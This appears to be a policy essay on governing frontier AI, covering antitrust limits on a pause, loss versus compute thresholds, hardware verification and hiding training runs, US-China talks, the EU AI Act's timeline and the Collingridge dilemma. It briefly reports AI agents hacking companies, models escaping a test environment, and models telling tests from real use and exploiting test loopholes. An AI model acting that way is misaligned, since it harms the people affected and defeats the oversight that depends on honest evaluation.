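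Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a pause as illegal per se, because it is an agreement among direct competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A pause might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Because Congress had decided that competition serves the public, the justices would not consider whether it was too dangerous for one industry. An AI company that defended a pause by citing the dangers of an AI race would be making much the same argument.

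Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. The per se rule has also bent before. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a college sports association's limits on televised football, because a league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. (The justices struck the limits down anyway.)

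Companies cannot easily design a joint pause to avoid this legal risk, because the features that make a pause work also help prove an agreement, which a plaintiff must do under section 1 of the Sherman Act. A signed commitment is direct proof. Notices of failed tests show competitors telling one another when to stop work, inspection reports show that each knew the others were complying, and penalties show that none was free to decide for itself. Dropping these features would remove most of the legal risk, but each company would also lose the assurance that the others are holding back, which is what distinguishes a joint pause from several companies acting separately.

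Using a mutual auditor is easier to defend in court because each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, and courts can treat rivals who coordinate through a go-between as if they had agreed with each other. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that companies make independent commitments without discussing them. This is legally safer, but each company would be unsure what the others will do.

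A company that lost such a case could owe private plaintiffs three times their losses. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court is enough to discourage companies from agreeing, even if courts would uphold some agreements.

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, each would be obeying the law, and there would be no conspiracy to prosecute. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Meanwhile, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

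The Defense Production Act is another possible route, because it gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Medical suppliers used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get equipment to hospitals, but it is unclear whether it would cover an agreement to produce less. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle for companies acting by themselves, but Congress could largely remove it by authorising a pause in the same law that required one.

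### Choosing a yardstick

Congress would still need something to measure. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman favoured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict vast amounts of text, so a measure of prediction tracks progress better than a collection of tests for separate skills.

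Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as if the model had given each token 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this typical probability, so here it is 4, and the model did as well as someone choosing at random among four options for each token. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

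OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the models' typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Their abilities changed greatly over that narrow range, so a small mistake in setting a limit on loss could matter a lot.

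Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss also has an advantage over a compute threshold, because it reflects improvements in method that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

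Kaplan thinks loss is a poor limit on its own because it does not measure what a model learns after pre-training. Much of that learning now happens through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. The Rupture Brief, using Kaplan's figures, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's capability index.

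In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that period.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game and expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can earn them in ways its developers never intended. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss alone might do harm even with every company obeying it.

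Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both predict the word equally well, but perplexity is 16 for the first model and 4 for the second. Scoring by the letter would fix that, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still each test on their own private code. An independent body could keep a secret text and test every model on it, but the companies would have to give that body access to their unfinished models.

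Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, which would help with any measure. The rest of OpenAI's proposal has more serious gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They do say that passing the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that is only part of a condition for lifting it.

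### What chips and data centres reveal

Governments are unlikely to trust scores that foreign companies report about themselves, so an agreement between countries would probably also have to cover computing hardware, which is easier to find. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law applies, would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts. Once satellites had located such a site, inspectors could compare the chips inside with the sales records of the few companies that make them.

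In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what chips are computing. Each chip would occasionally record a short code that identifies the weights it holds without revealing anything about the model. The developer would keep a log of its declared training runs, and inspectors would check whether the codes on a random sample of chips matched the log. If a hidden run used 1% of the chips at a site, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But the method depends on chips that their owners can't tamper with, and on inspectors knowing that the site exists.

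An agreement might also restrict the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors could check by looking at the wiring. Chips that pre-train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that serve customers can work in small groups. This check is weaker for reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of that stage producing attempts at tasks, which looks from outside like serving customers. The kind of training that escapes a limit on loss is therefore also relatively hard to detect from the hardware.

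A cheat can also use fewer chips for longer. About 4,000 H100s could finish the same run in two years. Better methods make hiding even easier because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that requirement hypothetically fell by two-thirds a year, within two years about 3,600 chips could do in 90 days what takes 32,000 now. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites to keep the agreement as strong as it was at the start.

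Once a model's weights are published, inspecting data centres is not enough to control its further development, because training a finished model further usually takes far less computation than building it did. Alaga and Schuett propose that participants keep the weights of frontier models private. This would require a bigger change from China than from the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs private.

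### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

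Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the Trump-Xi summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. The two presidents also described different aims. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control".

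Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would be very difficult to verify, because a foreign inspector can't tell from a weapon whether an officer approved its target.

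None of this limits what either country may build, and Trump has given a reason for avoiding limits. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Newsday describes the order he eventually signed as a process for frontier developers to share information voluntarily. If a voluntary process seemed to threaten the American lead, a binding limit would face far more resistance.

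The United States and China would have to agree on where to set any limit on AI. Stopping at current levels would preserve the American lead, while a higher common ceiling would let China catch up as American companies wait. Trump objects to losing the lead, and China has little reason to make it permanent, particularly while export controls restrict its supply of chips.

Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that the fear of China catching up was overblown, because they expected pauses to be short, export controls to slow Chinese companies, and those companies to avoid building frontier models for fear of the Communist Party. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since disproved the last expectation by building models not far behind the American ones. The argument about short pauses still partly holds, but it doesn't apply to a limit that might last for years.

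The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a post in which OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki call for an international body that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Their proposal goes further than what the two governments are discussing, and the body would need powers that neither government has offered to give up.

### Objections to limiting AI by agreement

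Agreements between great powers have usually depended much more on each side's ability to respond when the other cheats than on punishment by anybody else. Outside punishment would be weak against the United States or China, since both can veto action by the UN Security Council and other countries could do little to punish them, and many people therefore doubt that any agreement could bind a great power. Whether the threat to respond would be enough depends largely on how far a cheat could get before the other side noticed and resumed its own work. If inspectors would discover a secret training run within three months, a country that kept its engineers and chips ready would risk falling about three months behind, which many governments could accept. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, however, three months might be enough to decide the race, and the threat to resume would deter cheating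 much less.

Another objection is that a limit on AI would require wide surveillance of computing. This objection is weakest at first, when inspectors would need to watch only large clusters of specialised chips and could often check how much computation a site performed without reading its data. It gets stronger with time, because better methods would allow smaller sites to carry out forbidden training. Military data centres would be a problem from the start, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into them, and a secret programme would probably be there. An agreement that exempted them could still slow commercial development, but it would do little to limit the rivalry between the two armed forces.

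Limits might also protect the largest companies. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that safety fears have let these companies present themselves as the natural choice to write the rules. A pause could even be profitable, because companies that agreed not to train new models would save the cost of training while customers kept paying for the old ones. Antitrust regulators are suspicious of agreements to restrict output for this reason.

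How much a limit protects the leading companies depends on its form. Unlike a halt to all training, a fixed ceiling would let smaller companies catch up with leaders that had already reached it. Lawmakers could also reduce the protection by applying the rules only near the frontier and having officials write them. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for laws on AI safety and transparency that don't shield the leading companies from competition. Felstead wants any exemption from antitrust law to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it for ordinary collusion. The danger of entrenching the leaders is a stronger reason to keep companies from writing the agreement than to reject an agreement altogether.

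### Legislators ask the companies to go first

Some lawmakers would rather have the companies start than wait for governments. On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. Five state legislators signed it: Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California.

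The legislators were responding to reports that AI agents had hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They want developers to work together until progress on safety is demonstrably ahead of progress on capability. This condition for lifting the limit is hard to apply because there is no common scale for comparing the two. The legislators also left the companies to define the trigger, the measure of progress and the penalty.

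The state legislators were also asking companies for the kind of agreement that carries the most antitrust risk. Legislators can't waive the Sherman Act by signing a statement. Federal courts exempt some private agreements that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises, but the statement didn't provide for authorisation or supervision. A company that accepted the invitation might later have to defend itself against another state's attorney general.

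Bores and four colleagues wrote that the framework should not replace action by state, federal or international authorities. All five had led successful efforts to enact frontier AI safety laws in their own states, but they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could currently act.

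## How much faster than law does AI change?

The legislators' expectation is hard to test because nobody measures the progress of AI and of law in the same unit. The most widely used measure for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The simplest measure for law is the time between a law's proposal and the day companies have to obey it.

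### How METR measures the pace of AI

The best-known estimates are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a loophole in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on tasks of each length. A simple version is

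p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The agent then has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only half an hour, so someone who needs reliable work should expect far less than the headline figure suggests.

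METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, doubling every four months. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time, and seven months for the longer trend.

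Even specialists have underestimated that pace. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic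 error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Time horizons also exaggerate how much ordinary work AI can do. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, while most jobs require background knowledge, dealings with other people and judgement about what counts as success. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

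Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about research tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both measures doubled every four months, AI at work inside OpenAI would be about 20 months behind the METR trend, a short delay for a legislature. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026, so the gap may be widening.

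AI progress may be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other people can't check the estimate (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

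### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The table gives the main dates since then, mostly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
| --- | --- |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
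| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in products the EU already regulates (originally 2 August 2027) |

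The last two dates come from an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), of 8 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply with the first set of high-risk rules. An unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the amendment left in place everything that already applied.

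Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet them. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The EU had taken 39 months to turn the original proposal into a law in force. Member states were also slow to set up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

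The EU also had political reasons to wait. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe the Omnibus proposal as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that the proposal's supporters talked about competitiveness, but thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gained time without fixing this.

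The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on whether the standards were ready. Parliament and the member governments replaced this with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can now plan for a known date. But if most of the standards are still missing in December 2027, either companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to postpone the rules again.

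### Why the Act is not 860 times out of date

About 39 months passed between the Commission's proposal and the Act's entry into force. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(39/7), or about 48, over that period. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2^(39/4), or about 860.

The lower figure is probably closer to what happened between 2021 and 2024, because the faster trend fits only models released from 2023 onwards. If that trend continues, the higher figure would be closer for a law that takes equally long today. Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over 39 months. Lengthening a four-month doubling time by 10% lowers the factor from 860 to about 470, and shortening it by 10% raises the factor to about 1,800.

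Neither figure measures how poorly the law fits the technology. A speed limit doesn't become four times as outdated when cars become four times as powerful. The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to crude and sophisticated systems alike, so it doesn't need rewriting when models improve.

Some rules do depend on what models can do, but they usually fail when capability passes a certain point, rather than gradually as models improve. For example, a law requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes would be practical for an agent that takes ten actions a day but impossible to follow for one that takes ten thousand.

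The same proportional increase in an AI model's time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon therefore grows from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through that easy range after GPT-4, which may account for some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023.

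### Four ways a rule can stop fitting

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems that people often group together as law falling behind technology. There may be no rule for something new, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose.

None of the AI Act's original eight prohibitions covered AI systems built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although some countries already punished people who shared such images. A ninth prohibition (European Commission, *AI Act*) closed the gap 22 months after the first eight took effect. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the lack of any firm prohibition on AI that people could not control or contain as the most serious gap at the international level.

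It is unclear how the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, applies to language models. The law gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data in some circumstances. A company can delete a row from a database, but training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, and lawyers disagree about whether those weights contain personal data. A regulator or court could settle the question without new legislation.

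Rules for vehicles can cover too much or too little once software does the driving. Chesterman notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so an uncrewed ship could escape rules that should apply to it. Traffic laws in many places make it an offence to leave a car unattended, which could outlaw an empty self-driving car operating safely. Legislators can usually fix such problems by changing a definition, without rethinking the whole law.

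A rule that requires mirrors so that a driver can see behind the car serves no purpose in a vehicle that nobody drives, even though the rule is still clear and easy to obey. Of the four problems, this one does the least harm while it lasts, though it can raise costs and keep useful designs off the road.

### General-purpose models arrive during the negotiations

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on high-risk ones and required transparency for some others. This worked for a program that screens job applications, but a general-purpose model can also tutor a child and write software. If a recruitment firm built a tool on such a model, the firm would have to meet the strict duties without knowing how the model was trained, while the developer, who would know, might have no duties at all.

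OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so general-purpose models already existed. They drew far more attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later, the member governments agreed on a negotiating position that left the detailed duties for general-purpose systems to a later decision by the Commission. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to place duties on the developers themselves. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached in December 2023 added a separate chapter with documentation duties for general-purpose models and stricter duties, including testing and incident reporting, for those that carry systemic risk.

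The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models started to apply 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could not impose fines under it for another year. That is a long delay for a product that spread so quickly, but the slow negotiations also gave lawmakers time to notice that the original proposal didn't cover these models. If they had passed it in early 2022, the new law would have had the same gap. The Commission left the models out in 2021 more from a lack of foresight than a lack of speed, because GPT-3 was already on the market.

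### A threshold weakens within a year

The negotiators also had to decide which general-purpose models carried systemic risk, and they set the threshold at 10^25 operations used in training. This was sensible in December 2023, because developers had improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data, and a company can calculate the number of operations before training begins. Counting operations also avoids arguments over which test of danger to use.

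In September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues call using extra computation to produce an answer "inference-time scaling", and report especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. A measure of pre-training doesn't capture these gains, since GPT-4o and o1 have the same pre-training loss.

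The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations covers only the computation that goes into developing a model, not the computation used to run it. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. With 100 billion parameters, a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. A billion answers of the longer kind would use about as many operations as the threshold.

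Because the threshold counts only the computation used in development, a developer can stay below it with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The threshold also covers too much as computation gets cheaper, because ordinary models start to cross it. California's law has the same weakness, since its limit also counts only development. The Commission can change the number, but a limit on training would still not measure what a model can do with more time to reason.

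Compute thresholds are weaker than they were but still useful. Bengio and colleagues find that more computation in initial training continues to improve models, so the largest training runs are still a sensible place to look for danger. The thresholds are much less reliable for showing that a model below them is safe.

### The case against blaming speed

People usually adopt a technology more slowly than engineers improve it, which gives lawmakers time to regulate its uses. An AI model that could replace a hospital's booking system does not affect patients until the hospital buys it, connects it to patient records and trains its staff. Bengio and colleagues report that adoption is also uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

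This argument is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026. Some of the worst dangers also don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems from a test environment before customers could use the models.

Much law doesn't need to keep up with technology. Fraud is illegal whether a person or an AI system writes the false message. Chesterman argues that AI mostly changes activities that existing law covers, and that courts can deal with bias and unsafe products by applying human rights and product liability law. Writing rules for a new technology can even make things worse. For example, a 1984 American computer crime law, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison.

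Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024, before the EU proposed to delay the AI Act. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 81% thought AI would probably or very probably develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Only about a third expected the Act's approach of sorting systems by risk to remain suitable as general-purpose AI improved.

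When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the Act up to date, 84% of the experts rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important, more than for any other factor. Updating the Act through secondary legislation came next, at 78%, while 61% chose a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology. The experts were therefore more worried about having enough capable officials than about the wording of the law. One expert objected to the idea that regulation necessarily lags behind innovation, arguing that law expresses values that new technologies must conform to.

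The survey is a useful guide to what specialists thought, but a poor basis for a forecast. Only about one in seven of the 203 people invited took part, and hardly any of the participants worked in industry. Eighteen people answered the question about keeping the Act up to date, so each answer accounts for more than five percentage points of the result.

Lack of political will explains some delays in regulation better than the speed of change does. Chesterman gives the example of climate change, which governments still struggle to address even though it moves slowly and the scientific consensus is fairly clear. The experts in Ojanen's survey saw a similar problem with AI. While 86% considered strong global institutions for governing it desirable, only 28% thought them likely by 2030. Some also complained that European authorities had done little about ChatGPT's apparent breaches of existing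 data protection and copyright law.

The EU can also legislate quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force about eight months later. That was a fifth of the time the original Act took. A short amendment is easier to pass than a new law, but the approaching deadline clearly helped, and the EU used the speed mainly to postpone obligations. A lack of political will doesn't explain what happened to the compute threshold, though, because its supporters got the rule they wanted and it still began to lose its value nine months after they agreed on it.

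## Should rules come before the harms are known?

A legislature that could pass a law overnight would still have to decide when to pass it. If it acts before anyone knows what a technology does to society, it may regulate the wrong thing, but by the time the harm is clear, the technology may be too widespread to change. David Collingridge (1980) called this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology*.

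### Too early to know, too late to change

The dilemma combines a lack of information early on with a lack of power later. Engineers can understand a new machine very well and still have little idea of its social effects, because those depend on how many people adopt it and what they do with it. In 1900 nobody could have predicted the suburb by studying the petrol engine. By the time the effects are visible, people have built businesses, habits and other machines around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

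Collingridge discusses four sources of this inflexibility:

- Entrenchment: other things adapt to the technology. Car makers designed engines to run on leaded petrol, so removing the lead meant changing the engines as well as the refineries.
- Competition: a company or country that changes course alone may lose ground to its rivals.
- Lead time: if a project takes ten years to build, its owners may discover a mistake only after they have spent most of the money.
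- Scale: a few huge installations are harder to modify or abandon than many small ones.

Competition clearly applies to AI, and entrenchment is growing as companies build products on AI models and use them to write software. Lead times vary, since a data centre takes years to plan and build but a company can withdraw a model in a day.

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he proposed a theory of decisions under ignorance, where people can't list the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026, the company could comply and then restore access within weeks. Collingridge's advice therefore favours keeping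 a model on the company's servers even if nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

This advice doesn't fully resolve the dilemma. Flexibility has drawbacks, which in this case include leaving control of the model with one company, and people have to accept those drawbacks before they can see any harm.

### Why some risks are easier to control

Some countries have cleaned up their air, so the dilemma does not always hold. Edward Parson, a legal scholar, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and finds that regulators have done well with three kinds of risk.

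The easiest kind of risk to manage comes from a new technology that causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. The second kind comes from complex systems such as airliners and nuclear reactors, where a few competent organisations run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The third comes from scientific research itself, before anyone sells a product, as with the early experiments on recombinant DNA.

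Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths, though some estimates are several times higher. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

Parson also shows that growth can help regulators. As the number of cars rises, it gets harder to argue that their exhaust is too minor to matter, and engineers find cheaper ways to clean it. Supporters of regulation often lose at first and win later. But Parson adds that this counts as success only if nature does not suffer a sudden or irreversible collapse in the meantime.

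Regulators have had more trouble with risks that arise in unfamiliar ways, depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, or come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. The risks of general-purpose AI have all three features. However, training a frontier model resembles the easier cases in some respects, because it happens at a few sites and some of the danger appears during research. The dilemma is therefore probably less severe for training frontier models than for the many ways people use them afterwards.

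Uncertainty can also weaken regulation. Parson describes work on fisheries by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, so the people who profit from fishing press for the most optimistic estimate, and governments tend to allow too much fishing. AI companies have a similar interest in optimistic readings of unclear evidence, since the gains from a new model are immediate and mostly theirs, while many of the possible harms would come later and fall on others.

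Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing doesn't fully solve this, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

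The dilemma has already affected legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who objected that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. That standard is sensible for harms that start small and grow, but the first conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself. A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These disclosures can provide some of the evidence that critics of SB 1047 found missing.

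### What waiting costs

Suppose a rule would cost society 10 if lawmakers adopted it now. The harm it is meant to prevent has a 30% chance of appearing, and if it does, lawmakers could then fix the problem at a cost of L. Waiting costs 0.3L on average, so it is better than acting now only if L is below about 33.

The table varies the assumptions. An early rule that works prevents the whole harm.

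| Assumptions | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A later fix costs 20 | 10 | 6 | Waiting |
| A later fix costs 20, and the harm costs 5 a year for 39 months before the fix | 10 | 10.9 | Acting |
| A later fix costs 40 | 10 | 12 | Acting |
| A later fix costs 40, and an early rule works only half the time | 16 | 12 | Waiting |
| No fix is possible, and the loss is 500 | 10 | 150 | Acting |
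| No fix is possible, the loss is 500, and an early rule works only half the time | 85 | 150 | Acting |

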